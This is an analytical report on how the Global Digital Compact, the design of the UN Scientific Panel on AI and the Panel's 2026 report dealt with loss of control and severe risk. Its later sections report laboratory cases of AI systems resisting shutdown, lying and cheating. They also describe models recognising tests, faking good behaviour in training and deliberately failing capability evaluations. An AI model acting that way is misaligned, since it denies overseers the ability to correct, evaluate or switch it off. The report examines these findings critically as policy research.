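The Compact comes closest to naming severe risk in its introduction, with a sentence about "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". A slightly stronger version of that sentence opened the AI section of the zero draft, but in the introduction it refers to emerging technologies in general. The AI section now calls for states to assess AI's effects on "sustainable development and the well-being and rights of individuals", where the zero draft had "all societies and individuals". The new wording would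 still cover a disaster that affected everyone, but a reader would be unlikely to think of one.

The zero draft did not mention human oversight, but the adopted Compact mentions it three times. States recognise the need for "human oversight of technology", promise "effective human oversight" throughout a technology's life cycle, and commit to "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The life cycle runs from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", so it includes development and testing before release.

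How much this helps depends on what oversight means. An official who reviews a computer's decision to refuse someone a benefit exercises human oversight, and so does an engineer who can shut down a system that has stopped following instructions. Only the engineer protects people against loss of control. The Compact does not distinguish between the two, but it lists AI oversight alongside transparency, accountability and compliance with international law, which suggests that the drafters had mainly the official's kind of oversight in mind.

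The Compact also promotes open AI models, whereas the zero draft mentioned open-source software but not open models. States now count these models among "digital public goods" and commit to develop and share them by 2030, provided that they are "safe and secure". The 17 researchers had asked the Advisory Body to stop promoting such models. The Simon Institute's distinction would have made the most practical difference here, because states could have promoted open narrow systems, which are what most development projects need, and left the most capable models for later.

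The Compact applies only to the "non-military domain", so it excludes autonomous weapons, the subject on which states had come closest to discussing a red line for AI. It could still have included red lines for civilian AI. In the same text, states promised restraint on other civilian matters, for example by committing to refrain from internet shutdowns.

### How the requests fared

The requests that were specific enough to check compare with the adopted text as follows:

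| Request | Made by | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body like the IPCC | Group of 25, 2023 | Scientific Panel | Adopted |
| Compatible safety standards, developed through standards bodies | Simon Institute, 2023 | Call for "interoperable" AI standards that "uphold safety" | Adopted |
| More AI expertise, through scholarships and forecasters at the UN | Simon Institute, 2023 | Training partnerships and the Panel, but no scholarships or forecasters | Partly adopted |
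| UN measurement of AI's effects, with an accident database | Group of 25, 2023 | Impact assessments by the Panel, but no database | Partly adopted |
| An international forum for AI auditors | Simon Institute, 2023 | None | Absent |
| Compatible standards for reporting AI incidents | Simon Institute, 2023 | None | Absent |
| Rights for whistleblowers | Simon Institute, 2023 | None | Absent |
| Support for interpretability tools | Simon Institute, 2023 | A general commitment to transparency | Absent |
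| Citizens' assemblies | Simon Institute, 2023 | None | Absent |
| Procedures for military AI, and consideration of a ban on non-human control over nuclear launches | Group of 25, 2023 | Outside the Compact's scope | Absent |
| Early agreement on the features of artificial general intelligence | Millennium Project, 2023 | None | Absent |
| A separate category for advanced AI | Simon Institute, 2024 | A "risk-based approach" to AI as a whole | Absent |
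| Red lines | Simon Institute, 2024 | None | Absent |
| Recognition of the global South's part in the AI supply chain | Simon Institute, 2024 | None | Absent |
| A place for decisions on AI | Simon Institute, 2024 | A process for designing the two new bodies | Absent |

The scientific Panel is the clearest success, but many others wanted one. The Advisory Body had proposed scientific assessments in its interim report, and Milambo named the Body's work as a source for the zero draft. Governments had also shown interest. The UK had led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a member of the group of 25. The Simon Institute had not asked for a panel in its 2023 submission.

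The Carnegie Endowment thought the UK-led report had achieved a lot quickly but had a narrow scope, a limited set of participants and a short mandate. The UN's Panel was to be broader in every respect. This breadth is a drawback for organisations concerned with severe risks, because the Panel has to divide its attention among loss of control, jobs, development and every other effect of AI.

The group of 25 had also wanted its proposed body to build a consensus. The co-facilitators used the phrase "scientific consensus" in the zero draft and the first revision but replaced it with "scientific understanding" in June. The request could therefore be described as partly adopted. A panel can promote understanding by describing disagreements, but governments find it harder to ignore a finding that nearly all experts support.

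The zero draft called for "harmonization" of AI standards, which implies making them more alike. The adopted text calls for "interoperable" standards, which is closer to what the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had wanted in 2023. The change is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because the zero draft already used "interoperable" in several other places and standards had come up in the co-facilitators' talks with states in 2023.

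The Compact promises a lot of help with AI skills, especially for developing countries. The G77, which had far more influence than any think tank, had pressed for this at the meeting on 5 April.

Two provisions in the Compact mention auditing, but neither involves outside experts testing what an advanced model can do. States call on technology companies to publish "auditable public reports" as part of frameworks for online safety, and they promise "regular data auditing" to prevent bias and discrimination. The only reporting channels are for people to complain about content or conduct on social media, not for companies to report failures of their AI systems.

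In 2023, the Simon Institute presented auditing as a solution to both bias and loss of control. In the Compact negotiations, states accepted audits for bias but did not extend them to the dangers of advanced models.

The wording on interpretability also became weaker. The zero draft described trustworthy AI as "explainable", which was close to what the institute wanted. The adopted text keeps "transparent" but not "explainable". A company can be transparent about how it trained a model without being able to explain why the model behaves as it does.

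The Compact contains none of the four requests the Simon Institute made on the zero draft. The closest it comes to a separate category for advanced AI is the "risk-based approach", which appeared in the first revision and implies stricter treatment of more dangerous systems. But regulators often judge risk by how people use a system, for example in hiring or policing, and judging risk this way could miss a general-purpose model whose capabilities make it dangerous. The Compact also mentions supply chains, but only in a promise that they will be "stable and resilient".

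These requests are a better test of influence than the 2023 requests because the institute was responding to a specific text, which the co-facilitators then revised at least three times. The result suggests that the response had little effect on the wording, but it does not show whether any delegation proposed red lines in the negotiations and failed to win support.

The requests that succeeded were those that large groups of states already favoured, or at least did not mind. Compatible standards and a panel without power threatened nobody's interests. Red lines would have restricted the countries and companies with the most advanced AI, and a decision-making forum would have required states to agree on who was in charge. An organisation with no vote was unlikely to overcome these obstacles by submitting a seven-page paper.

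States left some room to return to these questions. They postponed deciding the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, which the UN General Assembly settled in August 2025. Campaigners later called for red lines in a public appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A high-level review of the Compact is due during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, and states have promised stakeholders "meaningful participation" in it.

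## Designing the Scientific Panel, 2024–2025

When states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI, they did not decide who would sit on it, how often it would report or whether governments could change its findings. They settled these questions between January and August 2025. The resolution they adopted lets the Panel study any civilian risk from AI, which would include loss of control, but it does not mention loss of control or any other severe risk. It also leaves out most of the measures researchers had proposed to keep such risks from being overlooked among the Panel's other subjects.

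### One report or two?

The main argument about the Panel's design began before states adopted the Compact. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on who should assess AI's risks globally. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) drew on that discussion and proposed two separate reports. Its 24 authors included Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, the founders of the Simon Institute, though not every author necessarily agreed with every point.

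In their plan, the UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved in writing it, as they are at the IPCC. A different organisation would publish a yearly report covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would have editorial control of this second report, and governments would do little more than endorse its list of questions. It would build on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio was leading for the British government.

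The paper questioned whether a single process could be both quick and politically acceptable. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years and requires line-by-line approval by 195 governments. Governments that take part are more likely to accept the findings, but a report on advanced AI produced this way would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

Scope was another difficulty. A report only on advanced AI would frustrate countries, possibly including China and France, that worried more about missing out on AI's economic benefits. A report on everything would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as the UK and the US might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

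Companies also hold much of the latest information about their most capable systems, and researchers often publish important results without peer review. Independent scientists could judge which of this material to trust. They could also write forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be more likely to dispute. The paper noted that critics had accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

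Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against leaving its own report entirely to scientists. They thought this might dilute the content on risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments. The UN's committee on atomic radiation works roughly this way, since governments review its reports but do not approve them. But radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries sit on it.

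No organisation was an ideal host for the yearly report on advanced AI. The OECD had the best record of producing such reports, but its 38 members are mostly wealthy countries and China was unlikely to join the work as an equal. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies around the world, was more independent and inclusive but depended on funding for individual projects. The national AI safety institutes had the closest contact with developers, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting one up.

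There was also a good case for one universal panel. The British-led report had involved only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, and the UK alone had set its procedures. The report covered general-purpose systems but not facial recognition or recommendation algorithms, which were already affecting many people. Ireland's representative complained that its tone was "excessively negative". A government that had no part in it could easily dismiss it as other countries' opinion. The paper conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led report would probably be the most viable.

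The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025), a group under the UN's Internet Governance Forum, wanted a single panel to cover both AI's opportunities and its risks, with technologists, lawyers and social scientists taking part equally. It argued that AI is mainly a commercial application of statistics with social and legal effects, so a panel of computer scientists would miss much of what matters. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also saw breadth as an advantage. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Panel can combine expertise on the most advanced systems with analysis of their effects on society, and that no other institution has the same scope and representation.

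A small delegation would also struggle to follow two reports, and governments could quote whichever suited them. Still, the worry about dilution is reasonable for loss of control. Much of the evidence comes from tests of the newest models and goes out of date quickly, so a broad panel could easily fall behind.

### The consultation

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators. They first met states on 17 January 2025, accepted written input through an online form from 1 to 21 February, and met stakeholders on 18 February, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

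The form had four main questions about the Panel:

- What should its mandate be?
- What size, composition and governance structure should it have?
- How should the nomination and selection of members work?
- What types of "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" should it deliver, and how often?

There were similar questions about the Dialogue's mandate, outcomes, participants and format, and others about how the two bodies should relate to each other and use existing UN work. None of the questions was about advanced AI or severe risk, so organisations that wanted to discuss either had to do so under a general heading.

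On 28 February, a week after the form closed, the co-facilitators published an "elements paper" listing points on which they saw broad agreement. They wrote in a covering letter that they had based it on states' contributions while "considering" the meeting with stakeholders (United Nations, 2025). Outside groups therefore had some chance to influence the process, but the co-facilitators were mainly looking for agreement among governments.

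The Simon Institute, the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience do not appear to have published any input on the Panel. They may have replied to the form or spoken to delegations privately. The Simon Institute's closest thing to a public position is probably the Carnegie proposal its founders had co-written.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (November 2024) concerns a group of experts advising the European Commission, not the UN panel. The institute wanted that group to cover systemic risks from general-purpose models comprehensively.

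### The Oxford proposal

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the most detailed proposal on how the UN Panel should handle severe risk. It responded to the zero draft of 19 March, in which the co-facilitators divided the Panel into two bodies. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-person Expert Committee to direct the work, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-person Advisory Committee to contribute to it.

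*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) built on this structure. It is dated 28 April, two months after the consultation form closed, when states were still discussing the zero draft. Robert Trager had also been a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, which called for a separate report. The Oxford paper did not repeat that call and instead aimed to protect work on advanced AI within the UN's own Panel.

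They recommended that states write four working groups into the resolution:

- **AI capabilities and risks** would assess what advanced AI systems can do and the dangers they pose.
- **AI impacts** would study changes to the economy and society, including effects on jobs, privacy and the climate.
- **AI accessibility** would collect information to help governments and workers use AI, and look for opportunities for countries to innovate.
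- **AI and the Sustainable Development Goals**, the UN's development targets for 2030, would study practical uses such as vaccine development and irrigation.

The zero draft let the Expert Committee choose the groups. States could have fixed them in advance to guarantee that advanced AI received attention whoever sat on the committee. The other three groups gave developing countries reasons to support the plan.

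A main task for the first group would be to agree on a definition of risk. The Oxford paper called for a broad definition that included malicious use, malfunction and loss of control. A diagnostic program that missed tumours, for example, would be a malfunction. Including all three would prevent the group from treating risk as only human misuse and ordinary errors.

The group could also propose thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk. The paper includes no examples, but a threshold might specify how reliably a model has to complete a dangerous task in tests before scientists consider the risk serious. Scientists could thus provide the measurements for a red line, while states decided what to do about models that reached it, including whether to ban them.

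The paper proposed that the group draw on work by the OECD and national AI safety institutes. It suggested the UK's institute as vice-chair, on behalf of the others, because that institute had helped produce Bengio's report. This would have made it easier to coordinate the two assessments or even combine them.

#### Balancing rigour and legitimacy

To protect the science, Morse and colleagues wanted to bar people from the Expert Committee if they worked for a company or government, or earned significant consulting income from one. Former employees could serve. Because companies know more than anyone else about their own systems, each working group could still include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society would also comment on drafts.

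To gain governments' support, the paper proposed replacing the zero draft's Advisory Committee with a council of 40 member states, elected for three years. The council would approve the Secretary-General's choice of experts and the Panel's annual report. The paper recommended that the leading AI countries sit on the council by custom, since a panel without them would have little credibility.

Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement with the report, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority (27 of the 40 states). A single government could therefore not remove a finding it disliked, such as one about loss of control. The IPCC works by consensus, which gives each government more power to hold out for a change. The paper considered consensus too slow for a yearly report.

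The voting rule has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. If the council could not reach consensus, it would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the report as a whole, so 14 states could block a report they could not amend. Governments could delay the annual report but could not keep its main findings secret, because each working group would also publish its own report and an update every year, and could issue extra reports on urgent subjects.

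The design was also demanding. The committee and the four groups would need 75 to 100 experts in total, and the groups would meet every two weeks, even though most of the experts would have other jobs.

### Human rights, industry and money

Groups that work on human rights and economic justice had different priorities for the Panel. Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal conditions that civil society needs, made a joint submission in February 2025, *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*. They wanted the Panel to collect evidence, develop benchmarks for assessing and auditing AI systems, and write guidelines for assessing AI's effects on human rights. They suggested devoting the annual report to these guidelines and methods, with shorter reports on particular uses of AI.

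They wanted the panel to have 50 to 100 members, including experts on labour rights and environmental justice, and people from communities that AI affects. An independent committee would oversee their selection. Members would declare their funding and other interests throughout their terms. Companies could not directly fund anyone's participation, but they could pay into a trust fund to support independent experts nominated by the private sector.

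The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network that includes IT for Change and Derechos Digitales, took a harder line and wanted to exclude "industry-backed stakeholders" from the Panel altogether, though the Panel could still consult companies. According to IT for Change, the Forum based its submission on the premise that AI is bound up with existing power structures and economic models. The Forum also wanted the Panel to make policy recommendations, and warned states against using the Panel and the Dialogue as superficial advisory bodies that delayed regulation.

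The Forum wanted rules to stop donors from influencing the Panel's agenda or decisions, and financial support so that people from poorer regions could take part equally. ECNL and Global Partners Digital also asked for this support, because people without a well-funded employer can rarely afford to volunteer for long. Global Partners Digital contributed to both submissions, so they are not fully independent.

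Some of these requests would also have helped people worried about loss of control. Companies have a reason to play down evidence that they might lose control of their products, so strict rules on industry ties would protect such findings. ECNL and Global Partners Digital did not want the Panel to focus on reaching consensus. They praised the UK's AI safety institute for stating openly where experts disagree, and the Oxford paper similarly called for reports to include all credible positions. The Panel could then report a serious warning even if most members were sceptical.

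The requests about content were less compatible. An annual report devoted to human rights guidance would have had little room to cover the capabilities of advanced models. ECNL and Global Partners Digital proposed that the Dialogue discuss which AI systems states should prohibit, such as predictive policing, social scoring, and facial and emotion recognition in public spaces. These red lines would limit uses of AI rather than model capabilities.

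In its comments on the zero draft, CCIA (2025), an association of computer and communications companies, said it was essential for the Panel to include industry representatives because so much expertise is in the private sector. It also asked for mechanisms to prevent undue political interference in the Panel's work.

### The successive drafts

The rules for the Panel changed considerably between February and August. The table draws on the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), CCIA's reproduction of the zero draft, CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* for the first revision, and the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) for the second revision.

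| Version | Who chooses the members | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees an open process | Early warnings; working groups; assessments at least once a year |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Assessments include AI's capabilities; experts set up working groups; candidates disclose their interests |
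| First revision, 15 May | An independent committee appoints 40 members | States and the Secretary-General each choose half of the committee |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | No mention of capabilities or working groups; disclosure only encouraged |
| Resolution, 26 August | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Working groups "as needed"; disclosure compulsory |

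The elements paper was probably the best version for people worried about severe risks. It would have had the Panel scan the horizon and give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies. The co-facilitators had described the paper as a list of points with broad support, but the early warnings, which negotiators had already cut from the Compact, disappeared again within three weeks. The zero draft, as reproduced by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), provides only for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field".

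The second revision was a setback for the rights groups as well. According to a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the co-facilitators had prepared it from states' proposed edits and their own attempts at compromise. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it "a clear regression", chiefly because it dropped the independent appointment committee and reduced stakeholders' role in the Dialogue. The G77 and China could not support the draft either, but for nearly the opposite reason. They wanted member states to lead and developing countries to get more help with their own AI policies.

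Governments disagreed most about how much influence they should have over the Panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to give it administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Their opposition probably made the Oxford proposal for a council of states unworkable, since the council would have had the power to change the Panel's findings. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

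The disclosure rule is the clearest example of a change that followed an outside request. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests only at nomination. On 4 April, a group of civil society organisations asked the co-facilitators in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) to make disclosure an ongoing requirement. By 4 June, the draft encouraged members to disclose their interests throughout their terms, and the final text makes disclosure compulsory. Governments may have wanted the change anyway, given their shared concern about technology companies.

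The limit to non-military uses became more explicit over the summer. In the second revision, the co-facilitators mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the third, which the United Nations published on 24 June, they wrote that the resolution itself did not cover the military development or use of AI. By the fourth, the limit applied to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital feared that this would exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

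The two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a silence procedure on 17 July and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one state probably objected, since the co-facilitators issued a fifth revision on 1 August. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) tasks the Panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel produces a yearly report and can also issue thematic briefs. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can give their views during these updates but do not approve the report.

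The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General must hold an open call with published criteria and consider expertise, gender, geography and nominations from states. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Panel therefore has members of at least 20 nationalities, and the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, can have at most four members between them.

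The resolution does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, loss of control, advanced AI or red lines. The closest references are in the list of subjects for the Dialogue, which includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight". The Panel may study loss of control in civilian systems, but its mandate does not require it to. The mandate excludes military AI, which rules out studying autonomous weapons and, apparently, the risk of armed forces losing control of their own AI systems.

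The main requests compare with the resolution as follows:

| Request | Made by | Resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad UN report on risks and benefits | Pouget and colleagues | Yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts | Adopted |
| A close role for governments in writing the UN report | Pouget and colleagues | None | Absent |
| A separate yearly report on advanced AI | Pouget and colleagues | None | Absent |
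| Four fixed working groups, one on capabilities and risks | Morse and colleagues | Working groups "as needed" | Partly adopted |
| A definition of risk that includes loss of control | Morse and colleagues | None | Absent |
| Possible thresholds for capabilities and risk | Morse and colleagues | None | Absent |
| A council of states to approve the report | Morse and colleagues | None | Absent |
| States' approval of the Secretary-General's choice of experts | Morse and colleagues | The General Assembly appoints the members | Adopted |
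| Six-monthly reports and extra reports on urgent subjects | Morse and colleagues | One yearly report and thematic briefs | Partly adopted |
| Lead experts with no current ties to industry or government | Morse and colleagues | Disclosure of interests, but no ban | Absent |
| Guidelines on human rights impact assessments, and benchmarks | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | None | Absent |
| An independent selection committee | ECNL and Global Partners Digital, IGF Policy Network on AI | The Secretary-General draws up the list | Absent |
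| A public call for applications | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | Open call with published criteria | Adopted |
| Disclosure of interests throughout members' terms | ECNL and Global Partners Digital, ARTICLE 19 | Compulsory | Adopted |
| No industry-backed members | IT for Change and partners | No ban | Absent |
| Policy recommendations | IT for Change and partners | "Non-prescriptive" reports | Absent |
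| Funding that cannot influence the Panel | IT for Change and partners | Donations are public, but companies may give | Partly adopted |
| Money to help under-represented groups take part | ECNL and Global Partners Digital, IT for Change and partners | Voluntary donations, including for travel from developing countries | Partly adopted |

Requests about openness and disclosure were the most successful. Meeting them placed little burden on governments and did not affect what the Panel might find. States did not adopt any request that would have required the Panel to examine severe risks.

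The rules on industry are fairly permissive. CCIA did not get reserved seats for companies, but four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to Oweke. The resolution provides no new UN money. It requires the Secretariat to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encourages companies and foundations to contribute. Publishing the donations makes influence easier to spot but does not prevent it.

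States had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, as Desmarais (2026) reported. China and Russia were among the 117 countries that voted in favour, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

States created a Panel close to the model the Carnegie paper had advised against. Its scientists write a broad report in which advanced AI is one subject among many. Governments don't approve the report, so they have less of a stake in its findings than they do at the IPCC. The paper may have been too pessimistic about this model, because the model also allows the Panel to report every year and publish conclusions that governments dislike. But the Panel only reviews existing research and has no right to see companies' unpublished test results. It can consult outside experts informally, though what it learns depends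 on what they are willing to share.

States also left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, which Oweke attributes to governments' failure to agree on more detailed principles. Its members could therefore still create a working group on capabilities and risks, adopt the Oxford definition of risk or publish minority views, all without asking the General Assembly. They could probably describe thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, as long as they did not tell states how to respond.

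## The Scientific Panel's first report, July 2026

The Scientific Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Panel warned that AI's capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also said that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. The Compact contains nothing comparable, and the Advisory Body had been much more tentative. However, the Panel gave little detail about its evidence on loss of control, and it did not define risk or propose thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

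### How the Panel worked

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, and 19 of them are women. Most work at universities. The panel's *Panel Members* also lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, as well as the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Only two of the short biographies mention AI safety or alignment, those of Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency and Maximilian Nickel of Meta. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer ways to build AI.

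The Panel first met on 3 March and had less than four months to produce a report. It split into seven working groups, on AI science, uses in society, economics, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance. Members chose their groups and could read any other group's drafts. A smaller group of volunteers handled urgent editing. The members met once in person, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and took instructions on content from the Panel.

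Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told reporters that the members had written the text in about a month and a half, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Parts of it look rushed. For example, the executive summary compares American jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but a later section gives the earlier year as 1940.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree will move towards the centre. She also called it the minimum they all agreed on. The report's disclaimer more cautiously describes a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot assume that all 40 accept each sentence about loss of control.

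The Panel does not appear to have invited written contributions from outside organisations before publishing the report. On 19 June Bengio told the General Assembly only that the Panel might "potentially" set up a way to consult people beyond its members, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Governments questioned the co-chairs at that meeting, less than two weeks before publication. Several, including Russia, Indonesia and Algeria, raised the autonomy of AI systems.

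Outside organisations could still reach the Panel through their research, because its job is to review existing studies. The report's 386 references include measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and a paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which took part in the group of 25 in 2023. Publishing a good study is probably a more useful way to influence the Panel than writing a submission.

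### Catastrophic harm and loss of control

The executive summary of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) contains the most direct statements. The Panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The Panel added that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating.

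Some press coverage used broader wording than the Panel's. In *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, Abdulla (2026) reported for the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw that there was no scientific guarantee of AI remaining under human control. The Panel's sentence about guarantees concerns only instructions. An agent that deletes a file its user told it to leave alone has violated an instruction, but the user can still switch it off. The broader wording is still a fair summary of the Panel's two sentences together, and Ressa said at the launch that "control is not guaranteed".

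Neither wording indicates how likely a disaster is. The Panel did not estimate the risk of loss of control, and the lack of a guarantee against it is compatible with a small risk or a large one.

The Panel also did not explain how loss of control would lead to a catastrophe. Its main example of a catastrophic outcome is misuse, in which people with little expertise use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks, fraud or biotechnology. The report does not mention extinction or existential risk. Bengio went further in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

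In a section on agents, the Panel wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. It was particularly worried that models could defeat the tests meant to reveal problems. A model might recognise a test, behave well during training so that nobody changes its goals, or pursue a goal secretly. For example, if a developer tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the model could fail on purpose, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards. The Panel wrote that a model might do this either on a person's instructions or by its own choice.

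It also described a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. On one set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers on tasks that took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on tasks that took eight. The Panel noted that capabilities had improved since those tests. Bengio told reporters that he was agnostic about whether AI would start to improve itself rapidly, but that societies were not ready if it did.

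### The evidence on shutdown

The Panel said that, to avoid shutdown, AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions, and models have lied and cheated. It did not name the systems, describe the experiments or give figures for how often the systems resisted. Its only reference for this claim is a 2024 survey of research on AI deception, which is too old to cover tests of the newer agents that most concerned the Panel.

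The missing details matter because the meaning of such a test depends on what the researchers told the model. If they order a model to finish a task at any cost and then announce that they will turn it off, a model that disables the off-switch may be obeying the first order. Disabling it after a clear instruction to allow shutdown is much more worrying. The Panel's phrase "violate their safety instructions" suggests the more worrying case, but readers cannot check this from the report. The Panel did make clear that these results came from laboratories, so they do not show how often systems resist shutdown in ordinary use.

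The Panel also gave few references for its other claims about control. The paragraph headed "Loss of control" has none. Elsewhere, for its statement that control methods remain underdeveloped, the Panel cited only a 2015 paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. That paper analyses in theory why it is hard to design a system that will accept correction or shutdown, and it cannot show whether anyone has solved the problem since.

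The Panel probably had better evidence than these references suggest. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which began as the British-led report on advanced AI. But that reliance means the two assessments' warnings about loss of control do not independently confirm each other.

The evidence on cyberattacks is much more specific. The Panel reported that advanced models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers of the Firefox browser used such models to help fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same abilities to find flaws before anyone fixes them. On biological weapons, the Panel wrote that AI was reducing the expertise an attacker needs, but that scientists still understood the extent of the risk poorly.

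### Does the Panel recommend anything?

States had told the Panel not to prescribe policy, and the co-chairs repeatedly cited this rule at the launch. One reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He argued that policy advice would politicise its work, and that governments could debate policy at the Global Dialogue. Another reporter suggested that decades of climate reports without recommendations had not worked. Bengio answered that scientists, including himself and Ressa, could still argue for policies outside the Panel.

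The report contains some general advice. The Panel wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for them. It called on society not to build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm", and described a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". It did not propose a ban, a pause, compulsory testing or any other specific measure against loss of control.

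The Panel came closest to making a recommendation when it discussed testing. It noted that AI companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly see only the results developers choose to share. It wrote that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Governments could easily conclude from this that they should require independent tests, though the Panel did not tell them to.

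### What safety organisations had wanted

The Oxford and Carnegie proposals of 2024 and 2025 contained the clearest requests for how a panel should deal with severe risks. They compare with the Panel's work as follows:

| Request | Made by | The Panel's report or practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of loss of control | Morse and colleagues | Discussed as a risk of AI agents | Adopted |
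| An agreed definition of risk | Morse and colleagues | None | Absent |
| Possible thresholds for capabilities and risk | Morse and colleagues | Developers' thresholds criticised, but no alternatives | Absent |
| A working group on capabilities and risks | Morse and colleagues | One group on AI science, another on security and alignment | Partly adopted |
| Fast reports, with extra ones on urgent subjects | Pouget and colleagues, Morse and colleagues | First report within four months and an urgent brief in September | Adopted |
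| Scientists' control over a report on advanced AI | Pouget and colleagues | No government approval of the Panel's text | Adopted |
| Lead experts with no current ties to industry | Morse and colleagues | Several members employed by AI companies | Absent |
| All credible positions included | Morse and colleagues | Disagreements shown on economics but not on loss of control | Partly adopted |

The lack of thresholds is probably the most important gap. The Panel observed that leading companies had begun to withhold models that exceeded the companies' own risk limits, and that nobody outside the companies verified those limits. The Panel's mandate probably allowed it to describe better limits, but four months may not have been long enough to agree on them.

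The Panel also took up two points that safety researchers had pressed on other UN bodies without success. The Simon Institute had asked for a distinction between narrow and advanced AI. The Panel separated systems built for one task from general-purpose ones, and wrote that task-specific systems are easier to govern where mistakes have serious consequences. The 17 researchers had argued that nobody can take back a model after its developer publishes the weights. The Panel agreed and added that developers of open models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, though it also praised open models for helping poorer countries adapt AI to local needs. Both ideas were common by 2026, so their presence in the report is not good evidence that the earlier submissions influenced the Panel.

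### Criticism of the report

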